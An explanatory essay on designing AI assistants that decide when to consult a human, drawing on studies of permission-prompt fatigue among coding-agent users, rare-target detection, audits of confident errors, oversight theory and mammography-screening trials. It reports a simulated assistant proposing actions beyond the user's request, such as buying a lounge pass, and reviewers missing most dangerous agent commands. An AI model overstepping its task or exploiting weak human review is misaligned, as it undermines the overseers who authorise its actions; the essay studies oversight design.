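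Developers report similar habits. In the survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the agent kept "asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so habituation may be weaker for requests that people recognise as risky. However, the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands than these self-reports would suggest.

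Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to stop developers from approving actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, the figure was 70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly.

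### Rare problems are easy to miss

Removing predictable questions also changes how often the right answer is "decline", which matters because people often miss things that rarely appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in a visual search when at most one image in ten contains a target. Radiologists and baggage screeners face a similar problem.

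Part of the reason is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in half the displays for some participants and in a tenth for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed the T more often when it was rare, and mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The researchers think rarity probably also has a smaller direct effect.

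Many remedies have failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the display a person has not looked at. Planting extra targets does work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed in displays with known targets and told people afterwards where those targets were. In one experiment, this raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. But when people searched for two kinds of target and the researchers planted only one, detection of the other didn't improve.

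Finding a letter is much simpler than judging a purchase, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose 72 of the week's 1,000 requests deserve refusal, or about 7%. The assistant approves 500 automatically, 12 of them wrongly. The 500 that reach the manager then include 60 that deserve refusal, or 12%. This is an improvement, but still close to the 10% that counts as rare in these experiments. To make refusals common, the assistant would have to ask far fewer questions, which would probably let more bad requests through.

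The assistant could also plant fake requests, as airport systems do when they project images of weapons into scans of real bags. Fake duplicate orders might help the manager notice real duplicates, but probably not a supplier whose bank details have changed. Each fake also takes the manager's time, and the payment system would have to cancel any that the manager approved.

### Whether automation erodes the reviewer's skill

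An important objection to asking less often is that people who oversee AI agents gradually lose the abilities that oversight needs. Mitchell and colleagues argue this in their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the unusual cases where help matters most. Auto mode has this problem when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, because the user may not have examined a command for hours.

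Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because tired people seldom read explanations closely and explanations can increase misplaced trust.

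Their evidence is suggestive but indirect. It comes mostly from research on other kinds of automation, people's own reports of losing attention, and studies of people who write or learn with AI. None of it measures how the skill of people who oversee agents changes over months of that work. Salerno and colleagues cite a more relevant study, in which students with coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less well. However, students are still learning a skill that an experienced manager already has.

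Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits within which an agent can act alone, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement. They also ask for regular practice, which a purely attention-saving design would leave out. Reviewers would sometimes do the underlying task without AI, rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks and share high-stakes work. The purchasing manager might handle one morning's requests each month without seeing any predictions. This would take time that the assistant was meant to save, but it would also produce considered answers for training.

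### Whether fewer, harder questions restore attention

The closest test is again the study with the simulated assistant, which proposed 18 actions. Seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass. One group of 34 people decided on all 18. For another group of 44, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for people to decide, including all seven that overstepped.

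| | Asked about everything | Asked after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 18 | 10 |
| Share of questions about overstepping actions | 39% | 70% |
| Average time per question | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |

People spent about 50% longer on each question when they were asked fewer, perhaps only because the remaining questions were harder. They blocked slightly fewer of the overstepping actions, a drop that could easily be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

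The test was weak, however. Participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, which was probably too short for much habituation, and nothing real was at stake. They may also have wanted some of the extra actions. For example, 88% of those asked about everything let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but not very alarming.

Running Claude Code inside a sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach, cut the number of permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how review quality changes with workload, but the relationship comes from a simulation, and a study of real reviewers is still future work. A proper test would follow reviewers for weeks, give some of them every question and others only the uncertain ones, and compare how many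 planted errors each group caught.

Until someone runs that test, the purchasing assistant's designer should not assume that a shorter list will make the manager careful. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh. When there are fewer questions, each one can also be more tiring. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding.

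Asking better questions may help as much as asking fewer. In the same survey, developers who inspected an agent's exact code changes were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that questions should give people something specific to check. For example, the assistant could replace "Approve order 4417?" with "This supplier changed its bank details last week and wants a $10,000 non-refundable deposit. Have you confirmed the new account by phone?"

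## Checking the cases nobody was asked about

With its cut-off at 97%, the purchasing assistant decides about 500 requests a week without asking the manager. Its log contains the manager's answers only for the other 500, where the assistant was unsure. Those answers can't show how often the manager would disagree with the automatic decisions. If the assistant's best guess is wrong for 15% of the requests it asks about, the manager could still disagree with 1% or 10% of the automatic decisions.

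People report some mistakes without being asked. An employee whose request the assistant wrongly declines will probably complain, but one who gets a more expensive laptop than the manager would have allowed has no reason to. Retraining on the log doesn't fix the unreported mistakes, because the log has no corrections for cases where the assistant is confident.

### Confident mistakes

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studies this problem in classifiers that keep advertisements off offensive web pages. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer checking random pages has to inspect about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it passed. Asking about the pages the classifier is least certain of doesn't solve the problem, because this finds near misses and avoids confident mistakes.

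The researchers instead paid people to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. For comparison, reviewers checked a random sample spread evenly over all confidence levels.

| Classifier | Errors among pages people submitted | Errors in the random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |

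A quarter of the errors that people found were offensive pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the random sample were near misses. Because people were looking for failures, the percentages don't measure how often the classifiers fail in normal use. But the method finds serious mistakes that a sample of ordinary size would miss. The company could similarly offer a small prize to any employee who writes a test request that the assistant would confidently approve and the manager would decline.

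Confident mistakes tend to come in groups. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a program trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The program can separate these perfectly by colour, so it confidently labels every white dog as a cat.

Their search method uses this clustering. It groups confident predictions by the features of the case and the level of confidence, then asks a person about a few cases from each group. It goes back more often to groups where it has found mistakes, while still sampling the others. On pictures of cats and dogs, it found confident mistakes more efficiently than random selection or choosing the least certain cases. However, the researchers had created the gap in the training data themselves, and they counted any prediction above 65% as confident, far below the purchasing assistant's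 cut-off. The method also needs features that distinguish the mistakes. If the request form doesn't show that a supplier has changed owners, the assistant can't group the affected orders together.

Current language models make confident mistakes too, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the question-answering test described earlier. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five. Such misjudgments are not limited to overconfidence, since a model can also underrate itself.

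### Random audits

To measure the disagreement rate among automatic cases, the assistant has to ask about some of them at random:

1. After reaching an automatic decision, the assistant sends the request to the manager anyway with a fixed probability, here 10%.
2. The manager answers without seeing the prediction or knowing that the request is an audit.
3. The log records the prediction, its confidence, the manager's answer and the probability of selection.
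4. The designer weights each answer by one divided by that probability, so an answer selected at 10% represents ten requests.

Auditing 10% of 500 automatic cases a week gives about 50 answers a week, or 300 in six weeks. If the manager agrees with all 300 decisions, the disagreement rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a true rate of 1% would produce 300 agreements in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the manager disagrees with nine of the 300, the estimated rate is 3% (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 5.6%), or about 15 wrong decisions a week.

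At a minute and a half each, the 50 audits take 75 of the manager's 750 minutes a week. The assistant can make room for them by dropping the 50 questions with the smallest expected saving. If it holds each audited order until the manager answers, the manager can also correct that order. The estimate will be too low if the manager misses bad decisions. A manager who overlooks half of them will report a rate of 3% when the true rate is 6%.

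The weights matter when some requests are more likely to be selected than others. Suppose over six weeks the assistant settles 2,400 small orders and 600 large ones, and audits 5% of the small orders and 30% of the large ones.

| | Small orders | Large orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic cases | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Audited | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Disagreements found | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Disagreements after weighting | 40 | 50 | 90 |

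The unweighted rate is 17 out of 300, or 5.7%, which is too high because large orders make up most of the audits but only a fifth of the cases. The weighted estimate is 90 out of 3,000, or 3%.

The designer can use the same weights to combine audits with ordinary questions. The assistant asks about every request below the cut-off, so those answers have a selection probability of 1 and count once. An audited request with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. Together, the weighted answers represent all 1,000 weekly requests, so the designer can use them to check calibration at every level of confidence. Weighting can't correct for a type of request that the assistant never selects.

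Random audits are slow to find rare mistakes. If one in 1,000 automatic cases is a fraudulent invoice, the assistant pays one about every two weeks, but a 10% audit catches one only about every 20 weeks. A deliberate search like the one by Attenberg and colleagues is better than a random audit for finding such cases but worse for measuring the overall error rate.

### Auditing more where mistakes are likely

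Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, showed how to concentrate questions on uncertain cases and still get a valid estimate. For each case *i*, let *f*ᵢ be the model's prediction, *y*ᵢ the person's answer and *π*ᵢ the probability of asking. Let *ξ*ᵢ be 1 if the system asks and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated average answer over *n* cases is

(1/*n*) Σ [*f*ᵢ + (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) *ξ*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ].

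The formula starts from the predictions and adds a correction wherever a person has answered. A case with a 10% chance of selection contributes ten times its correction one time in ten, so the corrections are right on average however bad the predictions are, though bad predictions make the estimate less precise. To estimate a disagreement rate, the designer can set *y*ᵢ to 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and predict 0 for every case. The formula then gives the weighted count above.

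The estimate is most precise when the probability of asking about a case is proportional to the typical size of the model's error, which here is the square root of the chance of disagreement. Nobody knows that chance exactly, so Zrnic and Candès use the model's stated uncertainty instead and mix the resulting probabilities with a uniform rate. Without the mixing, the system would almost never ask about a case that the model wrongly rates as certain, and if it did, the answer would get an enormous weight.

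The next table applies this to the 3,000 automatic cases, assuming the manager would disagree with 40 small orders and 50 large ones. Every plan uses about 300 audits.

| How the assistant sets the audit rates | Small orders | Large orders | Standard error of the 3% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for all | 10% | 10% | 0.95 points |
| Proportional to the true chance of disagreement | 5.6% | 27.8% | 0.95 points |
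| Half-and-half mix of those two | 7.8% | 18.9% | 0.87 points |
| Using a score that understates the risk of small orders | 2% | 42% | 1.50 points |
| Half-and-half mix of that and the same rate for all | 6% | 26% | 0.92 points |

Making the audit rate proportional to the chance of disagreement gains nothing, because too few small orders get audited. Mixing that rate with a uniform one comes very close to the best possible plan. If the score is misleading, the mix is still slightly better than uniform sampling, but using the score alone is much worse.

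Zrnic and Candès estimated how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. For the same precision, their method needed about 25% fewer survey answers than uniform sampling that used the same predictions, and at least 70% fewer than sampling without predictions. In an analysis of age and income in census data, it needed over 60% fewer answers than uniform sampling. But when they trained the survey model on only ten examples, choosing by uncertainty did worse than uniform sampling unless they kept retraining the model on the new answers.

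*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) is a later attempt to make the method less dependent on good uncertainty scores. It uses the model's past errors to estimate the best mix of active and uniform sampling, and allows for mistakes in that estimate. If the errors are estimated well enough and the sample is large, the result is never less precise than uniform sampling. On the election survey with a poorly trained model, this method beat both uniform and ordinary active sampling.

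*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) learns a curve that relates uncertainty to the probability of asking, rather than assuming a straight line. Ma and Candès used it to compare how common an enlarged heart was in chest X-rays of patients over and under 40. Each expert label was worth nearly three labels chosen at random without predictions. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the approach to statistics calculated from pairs or larger groups of cases, and also mixes in uniform sampling.

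For a single manager with 50 audits a week, a uniform 10% audit is a sensible start. In the example, a better plan gains less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a uniform audit is easier to explain and check. The more complicated methods make more sense for a company with thousands of audits or a much wider spread in risk.

### Predicting only when every surviving rule agrees

Audits show how the assistant has done on past cases, and the calibration procedure assumes that future cases will be similar. Some theorists instead look for guarantees that hold for any sequence of cases, however unfamiliar.

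Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) call their version KWIK learning, after their paper's title, *Knows What It Knows*. They illustrate the need for it with a program that has to find the cheapest of three routes. The program tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits a formula to what it has seen. The formula predicts 14 for the top route, which actually costs 12. The program therefore keeps taking the middle route and never sees anything that contradicts its formula.

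In KWIK learning, the program must either predict accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it is told the correct answer. It can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. With a finite list of possible rules, the program can meet these requirements by predicting only when all the rules that fit the answers so far agree, and asking otherwise.

Suppose the purchasing assistant starts with 100 experts, each a fixed rule for predicting the manager's decisions, and exactly one of them is always right. For a box of pens, all 100 predict "approve", so the assistant approves it without asking. For a standing desk, 60 predict "approve" and 40 "decline", so the assistant asks. The manager declines, and the assistant discards the 60 that were wrong. For the next request, 39 of the remaining 40 predict "approve" and one predicts "decline". The assistant asks again, because that one could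 be the expert that is always right.

Every question eliminates at least one expert, so the assistant asks at most 99 questions and never makes a wrong decision. If each question split the experts in half, about seven questions would be enough. An assistant that always followed the majority would make at most six mistakes, since each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining experts. If those mistakes cost $20 each, 99 questions at $1 each cost nearly as much as the $120 they might save, but the questions are worth asking if one mistake could ruin the company.

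The guarantee depends on one of the experts being right. If all 100 approve orders from a supplier regardless of who owns it, they will still agree after the supplier is sold, so the assistant won't ask. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) calls the assumption that one expert is right a major limitation and studies a version without it.

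The method also needs many questions when people answer inconsistently. Li, Littman and Walsh give a bound of 738 questions for estimating how often a manager approves one type of request to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

A KWIK learner may need too many questions to learn even some simple sets of rules. Suppose the manager approves a request only if it meets every condition on an unknown list, drawn from 20 possible conditions. A program that is allowed to make mistakes will make at most 21 while learning the list, but a KWIK learner may need to ask on the order of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, questions. KWIK guarantees exist mainly for short lists of rules, linear formulas and combinations of these, so they don't cover a language model that predicts a manager's decisions.

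### Noticing ambiguity

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) proposed a research agenda for keeping increasingly autonomous systems in line with their operators' interests. One topic is inductive ambiguity identification, which means detecting when the training data fit several rules that disagree about a new case. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses KWIK learning in connection with this problem.

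In the white dog example, the rules "dogs are black" and "dogs have a dog's nose and eyes" both fit the training pictures and give different answers only for the white dog. A system that considered both rules would ask a person about it. Ordinary training produces a model that follows one rule and can be very confident in it. A committee of models may not help if all its members learn to classify by colour because that is the easiest rule to find. The difficulty is therefore to generate the relevant alternatives without generating so many that every case looks ambiguous.

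### Consulting a person only occasionally

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a form of supervision that relies on predictions for nearly every decision. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, summarizes the project, "Counterfactual Human Oversight", which starts from the concern that direct human control becomes more limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes the mechanism, in which the system consults a person with a very small probability before each action and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have said.

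The system has to make each prediction before it has information about whether it will consult anyone, so the rare consultations are a fair test of all the predictions. The person can also spend much longer on each consultation than they could if they had to answer for every decision. The system would then be predicting something closer to a considered judgement than a quick answer. If it still does something bad, either it predicted the person wrongly or the person would have made the same mistake.

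This is effectively a random audit with no cut-off, and the right probability depends on the number of decisions. One version of the proposal suggests 0.001%. At 1,000 requests a week, the purchasing assistant would consult the manager about once every two years, which is too rarely to measure anything or to keep the manager in practice. The same rate could work for a system that makes a billion decisions a year, because it would produce 10,000 consultations. The proposal also depends on the system predicting well in cases unlike any the person has judged, which occasional random questions can't ensure.

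### Asking for help in unfamiliar cases

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can't rely on learning from its mistakes because some of them are irreparable. In each round, the agent either asks a mentor what to do or acts on its own and learns nothing. The aim is to maximise the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe, which is the product of the chances for the individual rounds.

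A low average risk isn't enough for the agent to survive many rounds. With a 0.1% risk in each round, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that seldom asks has no information about most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but together they make a catastrophe nearly certain.

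The outlook improves under two conditions. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough for standard methods to learn, and what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm that combines two kinds of question:

- It asks at random with a set probability, and uses the answers to favour the rules that predict the mentor best.
- It asks whenever the current case is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

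The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the questions about unfamiliar cases limit how bad each mistake can be. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks a question falls towards zero.

That share may fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its upper bound after *T* rounds is *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features that describe a case. After a million rounds, the bound is 10% with one feature but 72% with ten. These are worst-case bounds, so a real system might ask much less often, but they don't guarantee that a busy manager will get fewer questions.

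The design is useful even without the guarantee. Before the purchasing assistant approves an order, it can look for the most similar order that the manager personally approved. If none is close enough, it should ask the manager, even if it is 99% confident. The similarity measure has to be chosen carefully, because an invoice with new bank details may match last month's in every other respect.

### Cases to ask about whatever the confidence

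Even with audits and theory, there are some decisions the assistant shouldn't make alone, most obviously irreversible ones. If an audit shows that the assistant has been buying the wrong headsets, the company can return them. But if the assistant has sent a non-refundable deposit to a fraudster, an audit can only help prevent similar payments later.

Very costly decisions belong on the list even when the company could reverse them. Under the cost rule, if a question costs $1 and a wrong decision would lose $10,000, the question is worth asking at any confidence below 99.99%. To justify skipping it, the company would have to show that the disagreement rate is below 0.01%. Showing this with 95% assurance would take about 30,000 audited cases without a disagreement, or more than 11 years of audits at 50 a week.

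A third group is decisions that the law requires a person to make. The designer needs a fixed list of these from a lawyer, since no prediction can meet such a requirement. But a legal requirement doesn't ensure careful review. If the manager has to sign 40 documents in a row, the company may satisfy the law without getting 40 considered judgements. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article on regulating these systems, draws lessons about human and organisational dynamics, as well as technological design, from rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

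The list should stay short for the same reason. In the calibration example, 8% of the confident predictions, or about 40 of the 500 automatic cases a week, concerned deposits to suppliers. Asking the manager about all of them takes an hour. A list that covered 300 requests a week would bring back the many predictable questions that the assistant was meant to remove.

### When to collect a new calibration set

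A calibration set goes out of date when the requests or the manager's preferences change. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a mismatch between training data and current cases as a common cause of confident mistakes. In one test, they applied a program trained on electronics reviews to book reviews.

The most direct sign is a rise in disagreements found by random audits. The purchasing assistant's calibration set had a disagreement rate of 2.4%, so 50 audits a week should find about one disagreement. At that rate, they would find four or more by chance in about 3% of weeks. But if the true rate doubled to about 5%, they would find four or more in only about a quarter of weeks. A six-week total detects the doubling more reliably, because the chance of 13 or more disagreements in 300 audits is about 3% at the old rate and about 74% at the new one. The designer can use both tests, since the weekly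 count catches a sudden, large rise sooner.

Other signs appear before the audits have found anything:

- Coverage changes although the cut-off hasn't. If the assistant suddenly settles 600 requests a week instead of 500, either the requests have become easier or its confidence has drifted.
- More requests come from suppliers, offices or price ranges that are rare in the calibration set.
- Returned orders, complaints or reversed decisions increase.
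- The company replaces the manager, changes the budget or updates the assistant's model. A new model needs a new calibration set even if it is more accurate, because its 97% may not mean the same as the old model's.

Until the new calibration set is ready, the assistant should ask about every request of the affected kind. If the company has just acquired an office that sends 40 requests a week, answering them takes the manager an hour a week. These requests weren't selected by confidence, so the answers can go straight into the new set. After two weeks it would have 80 cases, which may include the minimum of 45 confident ones needed for a 5% target.

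## Measuring how much attention is saved

Each case the system decides automatically saves a question, but questions take different amounts of time, and some automatic decisions are wrong. A designer therefore needs to measure separately the questions avoided, the minutes saved and the errors added. All three depend on the baseline, which is the way of working the system is compared with.

### Questions and minutes

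If the purchasing assistant asks about every request, the manager answers 1,000 questions a week, which takes 1,000 minutes. With the cut-off at 97%, the assistant settles 500 of those requests and sends 50 of the 500 to the manager as audits. The manager then answers 550 questions, which is 45% fewer.

Suppose the 500 automatic cases are the routine requests, which take half a minute each. The manager still spends 750 minutes on the hard requests, plus 25 minutes on the audits. The total is 775 minutes, only 22.5% less than before. In general,

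share of time saved = share of questions removed × (average time of a removed question / average time of all questions).

Here that is 45% × (0.5/1). An assistant tends to be most confident about easy cases, so counting questions will usually overstate the time saved. Careful audits reduce the saving further. If the manager spends a minute and a half on each audited request, the total rises to 825 minutes and the saving falls to 17.5%.

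Recovery time reduces the percentage saved too. If each session requires ten minutes of recovery and there is a session every hour and a half, recovery adds 270 minutes a week under either arrangement. The total then falls by 18%, from 1,270 minutes to 1,045. To save recovery time as well, the assistant would have to reduce the number of sessions.

The remaining questions can also take longer. In the study with the simulated assistant, screening left people with 44% fewer questions but saved only 16% of their time. The designer can compare how long a manager spends on the same kind of request before and after the change to find out whether the manager is taking more care or just seeing harder cases.

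### Adding the cost of errors

At the calibration set's 2.4% disagreement rate, the manager would disagree with about 12 of the 500 automatic decisions each week. The audits catch about a tenth of these before the order goes out, leaving an average of 10.8, which cost $216 at $20 each. The 225 minutes saved are worth $150 at $40 an hour, so the company loses $66 a week compared with a manager who answers every question correctly.

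The assistant loses money because the questions it removes cost so little. A half-minute question costs 33 cents, so if a mistake costs $20, the assistant should ask whenever its confidence is below 98.3%. A 95% cut-off would be right if each question cost $1. The assistant would break even if a mistake on a routine request cost about $14.

But this manager has only 750 minutes. Asking about everything leaves the manager 250 minutes short, which is the time needed for 167 hard requests. If the manager approves those without reading them, and 12% of them deserved refusal, as in the earlier example, 20 approvals are wrong. With the assistant, the manager is only 25 minutes short and approves 17 hard requests unread, about two of them wrongly.

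| Arrangement | Questions | Minutes | Wrong decisions | Cost of time and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything, unlimited time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | $667 |
| Use the assistant, unlimited time | 550 | 775 | 10.8 | $733 |
| Ask about everything, 750 minutes | 1,000 | 750 | 20 | $900 |
| Use the assistant, 750 minutes | 550 | 750 | 12.8 | $756 |

The same assistant costs the company $66 a week if the manager has unlimited time and saves it $144 if the manager doesn't.

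The company can do better by always asking the manager about deposits. In the calibration example, deposits made up about 40 of the 500 weekly automatic cases and accounted for all the disagreements. They take a minute and a half each, so they belong with the hard requests. The assistant then settles the remaining 460 quick requests. The manager answers 500 hard requests, 40 quick ones that the assistant is unsure about, and 46 audits, which comes to 586 questions in 793 minutes.

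The calibration set had no disagreements among its other 230 confident cases. Their disagreement rate is therefore below 1% with 90% assurance, or about four uncorrected mistakes a week at most. The time saved is worth $138 a week and the mistakes cost up to $83, so the company gains at least $55 a week, even compared with a manager who has unlimited time, and even though the assistant asks more questions than before. Because the designer found the pattern in the same data used for this estimate, new audits should confirm the pattern before the company relies on it.

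### Choosing the baseline

Comparing the assistant with a system that asks about everything overstates the savings if nobody would use such a system. Suppose the company already has a fixed rule that approves 350 small orders from known suppliers each week. The manager then answers 650 questions without any prediction, so the assistant's 550 questions are a reduction of 15%, compared with 45% if the baseline is asking about all 1,000 requests.

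The assistant might not save any questions compared with ask-on-first-use. A program that repeated the manager's first answer for each item and supplier might ask only 100 questions a week. The assistant asks more than five times as many, so the extra questions would be worthwhile only if it made fewer mistakes. In the phone studies, too, the classifiers' advantage over ask-on-first-use was in accuracy.

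Comparing the assistant with random asking tests whether it chooses its questions well. If it picked 500 requests at random to ask about and approved the rest, about 36 of the week's 72 bad requests would go through, compared with 12 when it chooses by confidence. Lewis and Gale's 500-fold saving in labels was also relative to random selection, while KnowNo's reduction of 10% to 24% was relative to other methods of deciding when to ask for help. Neither figure is comparable with a 45% reduction relative to always asking.

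### Fewer readings in breast screening

Some of the best evidence from real work comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, Transpara, a commercial program, scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the scores and, for the riskier mammograms, marks on suspicious areas.

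The workload and detection figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
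| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These include cancers that the screening missed. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which rules out an increase of that size but doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no change in the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

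At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the 44% saving came entirely from skipping second readings. The scores and marks may explain much of the increase in cancers found. The trial did not test them separately from the reduction in readings, so the increase doesn't show that radiologists read more carefully when they had less to do.

The trial also did not measure time. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, which covers the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) estimated that the 36,886 readings avoided would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months. They assumed a speed of 50 examinations an hour for all readings, but most of the readings avoided were of lower-risk mammograms, which may take less time.

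### Predicted risk and predicted answers

Transpara predicts whether a mammogram shows cancer, while the purchasing assistant predicts what a person will decide. The two predictions are related, because radiologists nearly always clear a low-risk mammogram. In the first MASAI report, they recalled only 259 of the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7. But when a mammogram shows an unmistakable tumour, the risk is high and the radiologist's decision is still easy to predict. The trial's rule gives that mammogram two readers, whereas a system that asked people only when it couldn't predict their answer would not ask anyone.

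If a hospital's software hides a drug warning whenever the doctor would probably override it, it will also hide warnings that doctors override only out of habit. The designer would need to count harmful prescriptions as well as alerts avoided.

Predicted risk can help identify the examinations in which radiologists are least likely to find cancer. Among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, about one in 5,000. At 50 examinations an hour, they would read for about 100 hours for each cancer found. Skipping those readings would save far more time than dropping the second reader, but it would delay the detection of some cancers.

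### Measured reading times

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, measured reading times and estimated what would happen if radiologists skipped the safest cases. Their study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The AI labelled a mammogram "normal" when it was confident, and alerted the radiologist if they had cleared one it considered highly suspicious. It left the uncertain cases to the radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues call this "decision referral", a form of the deferral between model and clinician described earlier. In the study, radiologists still read the "normal" cases.

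The AI labelled 56.7% of mammograms normal. Radiologists who used it spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the others. If those averages held for all the mammograms, skipping the "normal" ones would cut reading time by about 43%. Eisemann and colleagues describe this as a 56.7% reduction in workload because they count examinations. The reduction in time is smaller because, as with the purchasing requests, the cases the AI could remove were the quicker ones.

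With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. In the simulation, where radiologists did not read the "normal" cases, detection was still 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and recalls were 15% lower. The simulated approach would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in "normal" cases, but the AI's alerts led radiologists to 204 others. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the alerts rather than from giving radiologists more time.

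The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for "normal" cases and used other software for the rest. The researchers adjusted for this statistically. They could not measure reading times without AI, so it isn't clear whether radiologists spent longer on the remaining cases than they would have without AI, or whether the "normal" label itself made them read faster. The median reading time was 99 seconds for cases the AI rated highly suspicious and 16 seconds for "normal" cases, so some of the AI's help also took up attention.

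### Saved readings as a share of the whole job

A large reduction in one task may free only a small part of a person's working week. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, estimated the effect of replacing one of the two readers in Norway's screening programme with AI. The mean of 438,484 recorded reading times was 41 seconds, but they allowed a minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work. Replacing one reader would save about 3.3 of the 6.5 person-years that radiologists spend on screen reading each year. Screen reading is only 9% of these radiologists' work, so this would free 4.5% of their time.

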